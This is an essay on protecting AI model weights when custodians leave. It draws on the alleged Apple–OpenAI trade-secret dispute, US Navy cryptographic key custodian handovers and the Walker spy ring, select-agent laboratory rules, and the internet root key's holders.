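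Keeping Tan gave Apple time to reorganise its hardware division with help from a 24-year employee. It also left him with access to its files. Apple now alleges that in January 2024, less than two weeks before he left, Tan copied the contents of his work Mac to a personal MacBook Air, according to IT之家's *苹果升级对OpenAI的诉讼，指控前高管唐坦离职前拷贝了数万份机密文件* (2026). He allegedly used Migration Assistant, a program for moving to a new computer, and took tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work mailbox. The copied material included product mock-ups, cost breakdowns, and employees' salaries and ratings, according to Engadget's *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*.

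Apple says that Tan consulted the files for more than a year from April 2024, and that he moved some to an external drive in May 2025 before deleting them from the MacBook. Tan had said under oath that he had made serious efforts to delete Apple material from his personal devices. OpenAI says the files synced accidentally and unavoidably through his personal iCloud account. Apple denies this.

In November 2026, Apple told OpenAI about its forensic evidence of the copying, almost three years after it allegedly happened. A direct transfer between two laptops doesn't have to cross the company's network, so an egress limit might never detect it. This is a good reason to keep weights off laptops.

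If Apple is right, removing Tan's access when he gave notice would have prevented that transfer, but not one made the week before. Making employees leave as soon as they give notice also gives them a reason to hide their plans. Apple alleges that OpenAI advised recruits not to name their new employer, so that they could avoid the "dreaded walk out" and keep their access for the standard two weeks. Apple also says some who left for OpenAI gave less than two weeks' notice. An employer that makes people leave immediately may therefore lose the handover and, before long, the warning that someone is about to leave.

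OpenAI contends that the practice also causes the problem Apple is suing over. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka rekabetinde yeni perde*, OpenAI claims that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal accounts, then makes those joining competitors leave the same day, before they can separate them from their personal files. Apple replies that it trains employees to keep the accounts separate and that its case concerns deliberate theft, not files kept by accident. OpenAI's argument is plausible for forgotten files but much weaker for files that someone searched for and opened after leaving.

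A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends immediate, automated revocation of access and a full device audit as soon as an employee resigns. An employer can follow that advice and still keep the leaver on the payroll for two weeks to answer questions while the successor operates the systems. If Apple had kept Liu on these terms until 5 February, his colleagues' questions in January would have gone to an Apple employee instead of an OpenAI employee. Their later questions would still have come after he left Apple.

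For most people who look after weights, this seems better than either choice Apple made. The handover is slower because the successor has to carry out every step, and a departing employee who has hidden a copy can still keep quiet about it. It would be harder with an executive like Tan, who could hardly have spent months reorganising a division without email or documents. A shorter transition on one closely monitored company computer would have limited the exposure, though it would have hindered the reorganisation somewhat.

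### OpenAI's counter-allegation

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had lost files in much the same way. It said a former employee, who had come from Apple and later returned there, had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts. The files included images, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI also alleged that this person had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* reports that the presentation took place months earlier.

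Apple replied that it had found no evidence to support the claims, that it has policies against using a former employer's secrets, and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against its own staff. Neither OpenAI's allegation nor Apple's has been tested. If OpenAI's is true, a company that develops frontier models failed to stop a departing employee from sending ordinary files to personal accounts, but that is weak evidence of how well it protects weights.

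### The state of the case

Apple wrote to OpenAI about former employees on 23 February, more than four months before suing, and said in its complaint that OpenAI never responded. OpenAI has published emails showing that Apple's outside lawyer sent the letter to OpenAI's general counsel, then mistakenly sent him a second email, meant for a former Apple employee, thanking the recipient for a phone call. The general counsel complained to Apple that no such call had taken place. Apple's lawyers acknowledged the mix-up, and OpenAI says it heard nothing more until the lawsuit. The exchange could matter because OpenAI's liability depends partly on what it knew. A former employer that wants to put a competitor on notice should name the person, the device and the files, and make sure someone replies.

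On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction that would bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from using the disputed information during the case, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Edward Davila said at a hearing on 14 October that he was "highly likely" to grant one. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets during the case and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce the agreement, but it is not a finding that OpenAI stole anything. He called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask".

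OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing its trade secrets and of using unfair employment agreements to keep staff from leaving, according to *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* (Mekelburg). Three days later Apple asked to amend its complaint with the new allegations against Tan. It had listed 104 trade secrets in August and now lists 481. As of 2 December the court had not ruled on the amendment, and no judge had found that any of the 481 items was a trade secret, according to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026). Both companies have asked for a jury trial.

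## Military cryptographic keys: the named custodian

Apple relied on a departing engineer to tell it whether he had returned his laptops, and he did not answer. By contrast, when the US military replaces a custodian of its cryptographic keys, the successor has to account for every item. A central office then compares the result with its own records before releasing the old custodian from responsibility.

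A cryptographic key is a secret value that sets up a cipher, so that only people with the right key can read a message. The military calls keys, cipher machines and their manuals communications security (COMSEC) material. CNSS, the committee that sets policy for protecting US national security systems, requires every department and agency that holds such keys to run a system for controlling them. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), usually called EKMS-1E, describes one such system in detail. The document's rules also apply to the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command.

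EKMS-1E took effect in June 2017, replacing a 2010 manual. Some of its details may have changed since, because the military planned to move from EKMS to the newer Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), as the U.S. Army Communications Security Logistics Activity's *Welcome to the Key Infrastructure Management Team (KMIT)* explains. By 2015, accounts that had moved to KMI followed a separate supplement, according to the Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015). But the practice of naming a custodian seems to have survived. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025), a copy of a US defence checklist, tells inspectors to look for a custodian's current appointment letter, or for a person who has signed for keys from another account.

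### Who is responsible for the keys

The National Security Agency produces most of the keys. A ship or base that needs them opens a numbered account, and a central office records what the account holds. For naval accounts this office is the Naval Communications Security Material System. Each item has a short title, an edition and usually its own number, so the office can ask about one particular copy.

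The commanding officer is ultimately responsible for the account but appoints a manager to run it. EKMS-1E calls this person the COMSEC account manager, while the defence checklist uses the term custodian. The custodian receives the keys, stores them, issues them to users and oversees their destruction. A custodian must be a US citizen and a permanent government employee, with clearance for the most secret material the account may hold. Anyone previously removed from COMSEC duties for poor performance is ineligible.

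The commanding officer must personally sign the custodian's appointment letter, and a new commanding officer must sign a new one within 60 days of taking command. The letter therefore never depends for long on the authority of someone who has left. At an AI company, where managers may change as often as engineers, a similar rule would make each new manager find out who looks after the weights.

Every account also needs at least one alternate, whom the custodian must keep informed enough to take over at any time. If the custodian is away, the first alternate runs the account for up to 60 days, after which the commanding officer must appoint a new custodian. An alternate would have eased Apple's choice between keeping a departing employee on and losing the handover. A company with a trained alternate can remove a custodian's access within the hour and still have someone who knows where the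 copies are. The drawback is that one more person has that knowledge, and probably access.

Users sign for the keys they receive. When a user leaves the command permanently, or goes on temporary duty for more than 30 days, the custodian must have a procedure for making someone else responsible for those keys. A sailor who transfers to another ship is a mover, since he stays in the Navy, but his old ship treats him as a leaver. The same rule seems good for staff who change teams at an AI company.

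### The change of custodian

The commanding officer first appoints a successor in writing. In the Navy and Coast Guard, the successor should already have completed a training course, but one who could not get a place in time has 90 days to finish it. The account must notify the central office at least ten days before the inventory begins, and the office then formally requests it.

The outgoing custodian conducts the inventory and the incoming custodian witnesses it. They have to see every item except components built into larger equipment. They also check unsealed keys and classified publications page by page, but leave sealed packages closed. If an item is at a remote site that the incoming custodian can't practically visit, or in a room they may not enter, the person holding it can confirm in writing that it is there. EKMS equipment can count electronic keys, and no witness is needed if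 the equipment does the whole count.

The two custodians also work through a checklist of more than two dozen items. They look for shipments that have not arrived, transfers nobody has acknowledged, expiring keys and missing backups. They also review the last outside audit and assess the account themselves. The checklist catches problems that an inventory of the safe would miss, such as a package that left another base a month ago and never arrived.

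Several entries concern access. The successor must make sure that the safe combinations the old custodian knew are changed, along with the computer passwords and the PINs for the key-processing device. The successor also updates the list of people allowed into the vault. The two custodians together update the records of who may order keys and collect them from the courier. Because the Navy revokes access as part of the handover, a former custodian should not be able to open the safe even if someone forgets to tell the guards that he has left.

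The custodians must correct any discrepancies, or take whatever action the rules require, before the successor assumes the account. A missing page from a classified manual is a reportable incident. If the successor cannot resolve a problem in time, the Navy advises the successor to record it on taking over and says the successor is responsible for reporting it to the commanding officer. A unit that finds and reports an incident itself cannot be cited for it again at a later inspection. This gives the successor a good reason to look for faults, as does the risk that unrecorded ones may later look like the successor's own.

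The new custodian, a witness and the commanding officer sign the inventory, with the second-in-command signing if the commanding officer is absent. By signing, the new custodian certifies having seen each item or having written confirmation from its holder, and takes responsibility until the next custodian takes over. The account sends the results to the central office and keeps the signed copy.

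The outgoing custodian remains responsible for the material until the central office has reconciled the inventory with its own record, preferably before the custodian departs. For a short time both custodians are responsible, which is safer than a gap in which neither is. Reconciliation should also expose a custodian who has deleted a lost item from the local list. It does not cover every item, because the Navy leaves some classes of key and equipment to local accounting, and the central office has no list of these.

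An AI company would have less time than the Navy and less power over a former custodian. If a custodian of model weights gave two weeks' notice and the company waited ten days to begin the inventory, it would have four days left to count the copies and resolve any discrepancies. The Navy can still give orders to an officer who has moved to another posting, but a company's former custodian may now work for a competitor. The company should therefore finish comparing the inventory with the custody record before the custodian's last day, which is realistic only if the record is already accurate when the custodian resigns.

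### Inventories, records and audits

The successor's inventory is easier because the Navy also checks its accounts between changes of custodian:

| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| Inventory by users who work in shifts | At each change of watch |
| Spot check by the custodian or an alternate | Monthly |
| Spot check by the commanding officer | Quarterly, with two of the four open to delegation |
| Self-assessment of the account | Twice a year |
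| Full inventory | Twice a year, and at a change of custodian or commanding officer |
| Outside audit | Every 24 months |

The Navy sets no limit on how long a custodian may serve, but with these intervals, a missing key should be noticed within about six months even if the same custodian stays for ten years. If an AI company counted its checkpoints only when somebody resigned, the gaps between counts would be longest for the staff who stayed longest.

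When a Navy account changes custodian, the two custodians check that it has the audit log for its portable key loader, a device that carries electronic keys to equipment, for the current year and the previous two years. If the log is missing, they have to report an incident. Under older Navy rules, accounts kept destruction reports for Secret and Top Secret material for two years. Either period would have been long enough to include Linwei Ding's first upload, which Google found after 587 days.

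The outside auditors come from the central office's audit teams or the next higher command. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-3E* (2017) contains their criteria. Custodians use the same series of manuals to assess themselves, so they know roughly what the auditors will ask. The auditors can ask for the clearance records of anyone with temporary access. They are also likely to check on faults found in earlier inspections, because an account has to deal with inspection findings promptly, according to STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026).

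The commanding officer's spot checks cover many of the same things. The Naval Communications Security Material System's handbook has sections for checking receipts, destruction reports, inventories, records of who has signed for keys, and emergency plans. The U.S. Navy considers the commanding officer's active involvement the one common factor in preventing major security failures. The Navy is judging its own accounts, but the claim is plausible because a custodian can easily neglect the paperwork if their superior never inspects the vault.

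These checks are good at finding missing items and incomplete records, but they are less useful against a careful spy who keeps the paperwork in order.

### Why old keys lose their value

Most keys have a start date and a date when another key replaces them. The account must destroy the old key after the replacement date, and a local destruction record needs a date and two signatures for every segment. The authority in charge of a key can order an early replacement if it strongly suspects that someone has compromised the key.

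A former custodian who has copied a key can use it only on messages sent while that key was in force. Once the network changes to the next key, the copy is useless for new messages, so the Navy does not need to find it or get it back.

This protection is slower than it sounds, because accounts store future keys in case of an emergency. The U.S. Navy gives minimum reserves for different replacement schedules. Suppose a custodian copied everything in the safe on the first day of a new edition and left that evening:

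- A key that changes every quarter comes with the next two editions in reserve, so the copies would work for nine months.
- A key that changes every six months also comes with the next two, so the copies would work for 18 months.
- A key that changes every year comes with the next one, so the copies would work for two years.

The Navy could shorten these periods by replacing the keys early, but only if it knew or suspected that the custodian had copied them. New keys also would not protect messages already sent, because an enemy who had recorded the encrypted radio traffic could still read it years later with the key for that day.

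The military has also built equipment that makes some copies expire much sooner. One secure telephone uses a card that holds part of the secret needed to unlock it. The secret changes each time a user inserts and removes the card, to prevent duplication. A copy should therefore stop working after the owner next uses the original.

Model weights don't expire, so a stolen copy keeps working even after the developer releases newer models. But the developer can regularly replace the keys that encrypt its stored weights, as the Navy does with its own keys. A former employee with an old key then can't open the company's current files.

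### The Walker ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union in 1967, while he was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. In the early 1970s he was the custodian of cryptographic material on the supply ship USS *Niagara Falls*, which made him personally responsible for protecting the keys he was selling. Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman whom Walker recruited, held the same post on the same ship later in the decade and also sold keys in his custody.

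Walker left the Navy in 1976, but the spying continued for almost nine years. He had recruited Whitworth before retiring, and Whitworth went on photographing keys until he retired in 1983. Walker collected the film and delivered it to Soviet officers. He also brought in his brother Arthur, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on the USS *Nimitz*, who took documents marked for destruction. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife, Barbara.

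Revocation may have worked perfectly when Walker retired, but he no longer needed access because he had found Whitworth, who still had it. Changing the safe combinations on every ship where Walker had served would not have stopped Whitworth, who was entitled to know the new ones. Apple similarly alleges that Chang Liu later learned about its projects from a colleague who had stayed.

Replacing the keys regularly did make the spying harder. Walker could not copy a set of keys in 1976 and use them for the next nine years, so the ring needed a serving member of the Navy who could photograph each new edition. Each new recruit and each delivery of film gave someone another chance to notice. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once and has no reason to recruit a successor, so the authorities may get far fewer chances to detect the theft.

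### What an inventory cannot find

The spies could photograph a key list and put it back in the safe. An inventory compares *R*, the set of items on the record, with *P*, the set of items present. It can find two kinds of discrepancy:

missing items = *R* − *P*

unrecorded items = *P* − *R*

If Walker photographed a key list and returned it, the list was still in both the records and the safe. The photograph was in neither, so comparing the two showed no discrepancy. The page-by-page check could not have exposed him either, since all the pages were there. Even a conscientious successor could have signed for a complete set of keys without knowing that the Soviet Union had them too. Laboratories have a similar problem with pathogens, because someone can grow a new culture and leave the original vial in place.

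The same applies to a company that compares its custody record with the checkpoints in storage. The comparison is worth doing because it may reveal a forgotten checkpoint. The company can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that nobody has altered the weights. Neither check shows whether somebody has copied the weights to a disk outside the company.

The Navy tells accounts to inspect new shipments for tampering, since an intact seal makes it less likely that someone has read the key inside. This is some evidence that a count cannot provide. The seal only helps until a user opens the package, and weights in regular use are more like a package that has already been opened.

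Logs could make weights easier to protect than Walker's key lists were. Photographing a sheet of paper leaves no trace on it, but a storage system can record who read a file and how much of it they transferred. This helps only if the system covers every route to the weights and someone reads the logs. A custodian who reviews the only record of his own activity can ignore anything in it. Under KMI, the account manager may not serve as the officer who reviews the audit data, according to the Naval Communications Security Material System. An AI company could likewise have someone other than the weights' custodian review the access logs.

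### Two-person integrity

After the Walker arrests, the Navy tightened its rules against leaving one person alone with the most sensitive keys. The resulting practice, two-person integrity, is to store and handle keys so that nobody can get at them alone. Crews responsible for nuclear weapons already worked under a similar rule.

In EKMS-1E, the rule applies specifically to Top Secret keys. A safe for these keys has an "A" and a "B" combination, known to different people. The Navy recommends that an account cleared for Top Secret have two alternates beyond the required one, so that someone who knows each combination is available when others are on leave or traveling. Two people must also be present to open a shipment that contains Top Secret keys on paper.

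Two-person integrity would have made it much harder for Walker to spy while he was a custodian. To photograph a Top Secret key list, he would have had to distract the second person, find one who did not pay attention, or recruit one. Two-person integrity offers less protection for keys below Top Secret. One person may process a shipment once it is clear that nothing in it requires two-person handling, although the Navy strongly recommends having a second person present.

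The second person also has to watch what the first is doing. The Navy forbids ditto marks and connecting lines in place of signatures on destruction records, which suggests that it has had trouble with people signing in bulk. A witness's signature is little evidence that a key was destroyed if the witness signs a month's entries at once without having seen any of the destruction. An engineer who approves ten requests for weights in one morning could similarly sign off without checking them.

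Two-person integrity also fails if both people are spies. This risk is plausible, since Walker recruited a colleague, his brother and his son. Splitting control among more holders makes collusion harder but means finding more replacements when people leave.

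## Dangerous pathogens: the Responsible Official

A US laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus answers to an outside regulator, whereas the office that checks the count when a Navy custodian hands over is part of the Navy. The regulator has the names of the person in charge of the laboratory and everyone with access. The laboratory must tell the regulator when any of them leaves, and the regulator can order it to stop work.

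Congress passed the law behind this system in 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The rules for agents that threaten people are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), usually cited as 42 CFR Part 73. The version in force on 18 August 2026 has 44 entries in its lists of "select agents and toxins", from ricin to the smallpox virus.

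The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) enforces the rules with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a branch of the Department of Agriculture that has parallel rules for animal and plant diseases. Together they run the Federal Select Agent Program. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations, and 8,902 people had approval to use their select agents, according to its annual report (2025). Universities and other academic bodies made up 36% of the organisations. The rest were government laboratories, companies and non-profit bodies.

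### The people in charge

The Responsible Official is the person an organisation designates, and gives the authority, to ensure that it complies with the rules. Under section 73.9, this person must be physically present at the site, not just available by phone, and must ensure that every room where the organisation uses or stores select agents is inspected each year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* (2016) allows only one Responsible Official at a time. The official can delegate tasks such as training and record-keeping but remains responsible for them. Nobody can hold the post at two organisations, so a laboratory cannot appoint a consultant who already holds it elsewhere.

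An alternate Responsible Official takes over when the official is absent, and needs the same government approval and the same authority. An organisation may appoint several alternates, but section 73.9 does not require any. The Navy, by contrast, requires an alternate for every account.

A principal investigator is the scientist responsible to the organisation for a project's scientific and technical direction. A large university may have many. The Responsible Official and the principal investigators share the work of a custodian. The official oversees compliance across the site, while each principal investigator controls particular vials and probably knows best what is in them. An AI company could divide the work the same way between a security officer and the heads of its research teams.

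Everyone who needs access, including the Responsible Official, must first get government approval based on a security risk assessment. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks records electronically for legal grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the United States. In 2024 it identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Four of them appealed without success.

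Approval lasts for up to three years. A records check can exclude someone with a conviction, but it would not have flagged Linwei Ding unless he already had a record. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the CDC (2012) therefore also required organisations to assess staff before granting access and monitor them afterwards. Under section 73.11(f), organisations must have procedures for staff to report any problem, their own or a colleague's, that could make access unsafe. These checks continue throughout a person's employment, so they may catch a problem before anyone resigns, but they depend on colleagues being willing to report one another.

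Under section 73.10(b) of the rules, a person has access if they possess a select agent or have "the ability to gain possession" of one. A technician who can open the freezer has access even if she has never touched a vial. Applied to model weights, the same definition would cover an administrator who can grant himself permission to read them, though he might not appear on any list of their users.

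### What happens when someone leaves

The duties that arise from staff turnover are spread across several sections:

| Event | What the organisation must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| It plans to replace its Responsible Official | Apply to amend its registration and wait for approval | 73.7(i) |
| It loses its Responsible Official | Tell the CDC or APHIS immediately; appoint an approved replacement to keep possessing or using the agents | 73.7(j) |
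| It ends a person's access | Tell the CDC or APHIS immediately and give the reasons | 73.10(k) |
| That person also has access as a visitor elsewhere | Tell the other organisation's Responsible Official immediately | 73.10(e) |
| Staff change | Have a protocol for changing locks or access permissions | 73.11(c)(5) |
| A person's role changes | Adjust their access to related files, equipment and software | 73.11(c)(9)(ii) |
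| A principal investigator leaves or arrives | Audit the full inventory of that person's agents in long-term storage | 73.11(e)(2) |

An organisation can arrange a successor before a Responsible Official retires, but not before one dies or resigns without notice. If nobody else is approved for the role, the organisation cannot lawfully work with the agents, or even store them, until the government approves a replacement. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to appoint an alternate, although the rules make this optional. An AI company that lost the only custodian of its weights would have no deadline for replacing that person unless it set one itself.

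In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 46 changes of Responsible Official, or one for every five registered organisations. If that year was typical, an official stays in the post for about five years on average.

The duty to report the end of a person's access applies even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the incident reporting that some AI laws require. A laboratory must report a postdoctoral researcher's ordinary departure as well as a dismissal for theft. The regulator can therefore keep its own list of who has access and compare it with the laboratory's. Without these reports, an inspector who found a former employee on the laboratory's list could not easily tell whether the person had left last week or two years ago.

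Organisations also need to warn each other, because some scientists work at several sites. At the end of 2024, 8,902 approved people held 9,225 access approvals. When a university dismisses a researcher who also visits a government laboratory, changing the university's locks doesn't end the researcher's access to the laboratory.

Adding a person takes longer than removing one because a new researcher has to wait for the FBI's check, while the program's computer system handles removals automatically. When an employee changes roles at an ordinary company, adding their new access is often faster than removing the old.

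Section 73.11(c)(5) requires the organisation to have a protocol for changing locks and permissions after staff changes, but sets no deadline. A laboratory could presumably write a protocol that allows a week, and a leaver's code would then work for a week without breaching the protocol. The regulator can still object, because the security plan as a whole must be good enough to prevent unauthorised access. The rule on computer access has no deadline either, but it expressly covers staff who change roles.

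### What the audit counts

The audit under section 73.11(e)(2) takes place both when a principal investigator leaves and when one arrives. If a successor starts three months later, the laboratory has to count the relevant vials twice, and the second count should reveal any that disappeared in between. Unlike naval custodians, the two scientists do not have to count together, and often they could not, because a university may take months to fill a post.

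The audit covers only agents in long-term storage, such as a freezer or a freeze-dried collection, and not the cultures a scientist is growing that week. For each stored agent, the laboratory must record the strain, the source, the location, and who moved it and when. It must also explain any discrepancy in writing. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the organisation is accountable for every vial, not just each type of agent.

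The inventory rules for toxins are different. Section 73.17 requires a laboratory to record the initial and current amount of each toxin in suitable units, such as milligrams, and the quantity anyone uses. A laboratory that received 500 milligrams of ricin and used 120 should have 380 left. If it has 350, someone has to explain the missing 30. Tracking the quantity works because ricin does not reproduce. A scientist could take a trace of bacteria too small to notice, grow it elsewhere and leave the vial looking full, so the rules for select agents require a record of vials and their movements, but not of a remaining quantity.

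Counting vials, like counting copies of model weights, cannot reveal a secret copy, so the records of who handled the vials matter more. Section 73.17 also requires laboratories to log the name, date and time of every entry to an area containing select agents, but this log does not show what people did inside.

A change of principal investigator can change which rules apply. A toxin is exempt if the amount under one principal investigator's control stays below a limit, which is 1,000 milligrams for ricin. If a scientist with 600 milligrams of ricin leaves and a colleague with another 600 takes over her stock, the colleague has 1,200 milligrams and needs a registration, although each was below the limit before. A successor who signs for the vials without adding up the amounts could therefore break the law.

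Scientists often kill a microbe in a way that preserves the features they want to study, and the rules no longer cover it once tests confirm that it is dead. Under section 73.9(a)(9), the Responsible Official must also review the procedures for killing microbes this way after any change of principal investigator. This seems sensible, because a small change in how a new team heats or otherwise treats a sample could leave some of the microbes alive.

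### The smallpox vials of 2014

On 1 July 2014, scientists clearing out a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory found vials labelled "variola", the scientific name of the smallpox virus. The laboratory was on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. International agreement allows only two laboratories to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and the other in Siberia. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said the vials seemed to date from the 1950s, and its tests found smallpox DNA in six of them. Virus from two of the six still grew in culture.

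The vials were part of a forgotten collection of 327 in a storage room, according to the FDA. The people who had put them there had long since left. The FDA had taken over the laboratory from the NIH in 1972. If the vials were already there, they were overlooked during that handover and in every later stocktaking. They were found only because the FDA was moving the laboratory to another campus.

In a later review, the FDA attributed the oversight to incomplete inventories and to shared cold storage whose contents nobody was clearly responsible for. In August 2014 the White House urged federal laboratories to pause and check their stocks. The NIH searched its own laboratories and found more undeclared material, including ricin and plague bacteria. There was no evidence that the smallpox vials had infected anyone.

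An audit under today's rule might not have found the vials either. The rule requires an audit of the agents under a principal investigator's control when that person leaves, but a box that belongs to nobody has no such investigator. Section 73.11(e)(1) also requires an audit when a laboratory moves a collection, but that too covers select agents in a known collection. To find an orphaned vial, someone has to open every box in the freezer, including those no one claims.

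People have found select agents at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), in which the training company Learn Laws summarises an official notice. Some of the samples came from the studies of departed staff, and nobody had taken over custody of them. Others had outdated names on their labels, so people might not have recognised them as regulated agents. Similarly, a file name such as "run7_final_old" can keep people from recognising a valuable checkpoint.

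The rules still have no separate procedure for reporting these finds. In January 2024, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed defining a "discovery" as finding an agent that the organisation did not know existed, and a "loss" as being unable to account for an agent it knew it had. These are the two discrepancies an inventory can find, unrecorded items and missing items. But CDC left this part of the proposal to a separate action when it updated the list of agents (FR Tracker, 2024).

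Learn Laws reports that in September 2026 the CDC proposed a separate form for reporting discovered samples and an explicit duty to report them immediately. Until then, laboratories had used the form for thefts, losses and releases, which does not fit cases where someone finds more samples than expected. A standard form would help the regulator learn how often departing staff leave orphaned samples.

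An AI company's search is easier than the FDA's was, because the company can automatically scan its storage for very large files and ask who is responsible for each one. Someone searching a freezer has to read old labels by hand. The scan would miss a disk in a drawer, and perhaps a checkpoint split into many small files.

### Inspections, records and penalties

Under section 73.18, inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant records. Organisations must keep those records for three years, so a laboratory may have discarded the audit from a departure four years ago. Renewal inspections also typically take place every three years.

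An organisation with serious and repeated failings can agree to a corrective action plan with deadlines. If it declines, the Federal Select Agent Program expects it to resolve the problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration. Under section 73.8, the regulator can suspend or revoke an organisation's registration if it breaks the rules, or to protect public health. The organisation must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them, and follow instructions on what to do with them. It has 30 days to appeal, and a revocation remains in force until the final decision.

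The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services can also impose fines under section 73.21. The 2002 law set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and the government raises these amounts each year for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

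A fine of half a million dollars is serious for a university, but it would matter far less to a company that spends billions on computing than an order to stop using its models. The power to suspend registration probably does more than the fine to make a large organisation appoint an alternate and count its vials.

An organisation giving up its registration must prove that it has destroyed every select agent or transferred it to another registered organisation. This is stricter than an employee's leaving certificate, which may be only a promise. The regulator can require proof because it knows from the inventory what the organisation had. A company that wants similar proof from a departing employee needs an equally good list of the copies that person held.

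### Thefts, losses and releases in 2024

The newest annual report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covers 2024 and came out in September 2025. It counts 196 inspections, some covering more than one purpose. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one organisation for investigation and a possible fine because the organisation had not met the rules on inventories and records.

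Organisations reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. The Federal Select Agent Program counts an unlawful taking as a theft and a failure to account for an agent as a loss. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the organisation recovered the agent.

A release is an incident, such as a needle injury or a spill, that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the main containment barriers. Registered organisations reported 83 of the 273 releases, and unregistered ones reported the other 190. The unregistered organisations include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may handle a patient's sample before learning what is in it. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well registered laboratories look after their stocks. None of the releases made anyone ill.

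The absence of reported thefts is encouraging, but laboratories can report only the thefts they notice. The program also told the FBI about one matter involving a former employee "associated with a loss". It gives no details, so it is unclear whether the person took something or just left poor records.

The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) counted 164 final inspection reports for 2025, which took 19 business days on average. Some of these reports may concern inspections from late 2024, so the count does not show that inspections fell.

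### Complaints about cost and delay

Many scientists, farmers and others affected by research on select agents think that the rules delay useful work. In March 2020 the CDC asked whether it should remove several agents from its list and received 335 comments. Of the commenters, 286 wanted it to drop *Brucella abortus*, a bacterium that infects cattle, to make research on livestock vaccines and tests easier. Six made a similar case for *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever.

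A few commenters opposed removing *Brucella* because a small dose can infect laboratory staff, and one feared that hospitals would stop reporting exposures. The CDC agreed about the small dose but replied that the disease rarely kills, seldom spreads between people and responds to antibiotics. It proposed to remove *Brucella abortus* and two related species but keep *Coxiella*. The agency justified its decision mainly by how dangerous the bacteria were, so it did not accept expense alone as a reason to drop a rule.

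The removal took effect on 16 January 2025, almost five years after the CDC asked for comments. Laboratories had to keep applying the full rules to *Brucella* in the meantime. Registration can also be slow. One organisation that applied in 2019 was not approved until 2024, though it may have caused some of the delay itself.

Under section 73.10(f), a Responsible Official can ask for a faster security risk assessment if there is good cause, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. This would help an organisation that had lost its official and had no approved alternate, if the government accepted its reasons, but having someone approved in advance would be safer.

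The proposed discovery form has again raised the question of how much the program burdens laboratories. Learn Laws reports that the CDC expects the program's paperwork to take 8,919 hours a year, 5,416 more than its previous estimate, partly because the old figure was too low. If registered organisations did all of it, each would spend about 39 hours a year. The CDC also asked whether it would be too burdensome for a registered laboratory to report a discovered vial and then amend its registration for the same vial. A second form seems a small burden compared with the cost of guards, alarms and secure laboratories, but a researcher who expects trouble for reporting an old vial may be tempted to destroy it quietly.

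## The internet's root key: replacing a key holder

A pathogen laboratory may have to stop work when a single official leaves. Twenty-one outside volunteers share control of the internet's root signing key, so its operator can continue when one of them resigns or dies.

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its original design had no strong way to check that an answer was genuine, so engineers later added digital signatures in an extension called DNSSEC. A computer checks a signed answer against a key, then checks that key against a signature from the level above, and so on up to the root, the top of the system. Anyone with the private half of the root key could sign false answers that would pass all of these checks.

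ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, has its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) look after the key. PTI publishes its rules under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority). According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the key is in hardware security modules, devices that use a key internally and release it only in encrypted form. PTI has modules at two facilities, in Virginia and California. Each quarter it holds a ceremony to sign the keys of Verisign, the company that signs the root's contents, with the root key. Nobody who helps control PTI's key may also help control Verisign's.

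### Who controls the key

A quorum is the minimum number of holders who must act together. PTI has a different quorum for using the root key than for recovering it from a backup:

| Role | Holders | Quorum | What each holder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 14, seven for each facility | 3 of 7 to use the root key | A physical key to a deposit box at the facility, which contains the officer's cards |
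| Recovery key share holder | 7, for both facilities | 5 of 7 to rebuild the key that decrypts the backups | A smart card in a tamper-evident bag, usually in a bank |
| Safe security controller | 8, two for each of four safes | 1 for each safe | The combination of one safe |
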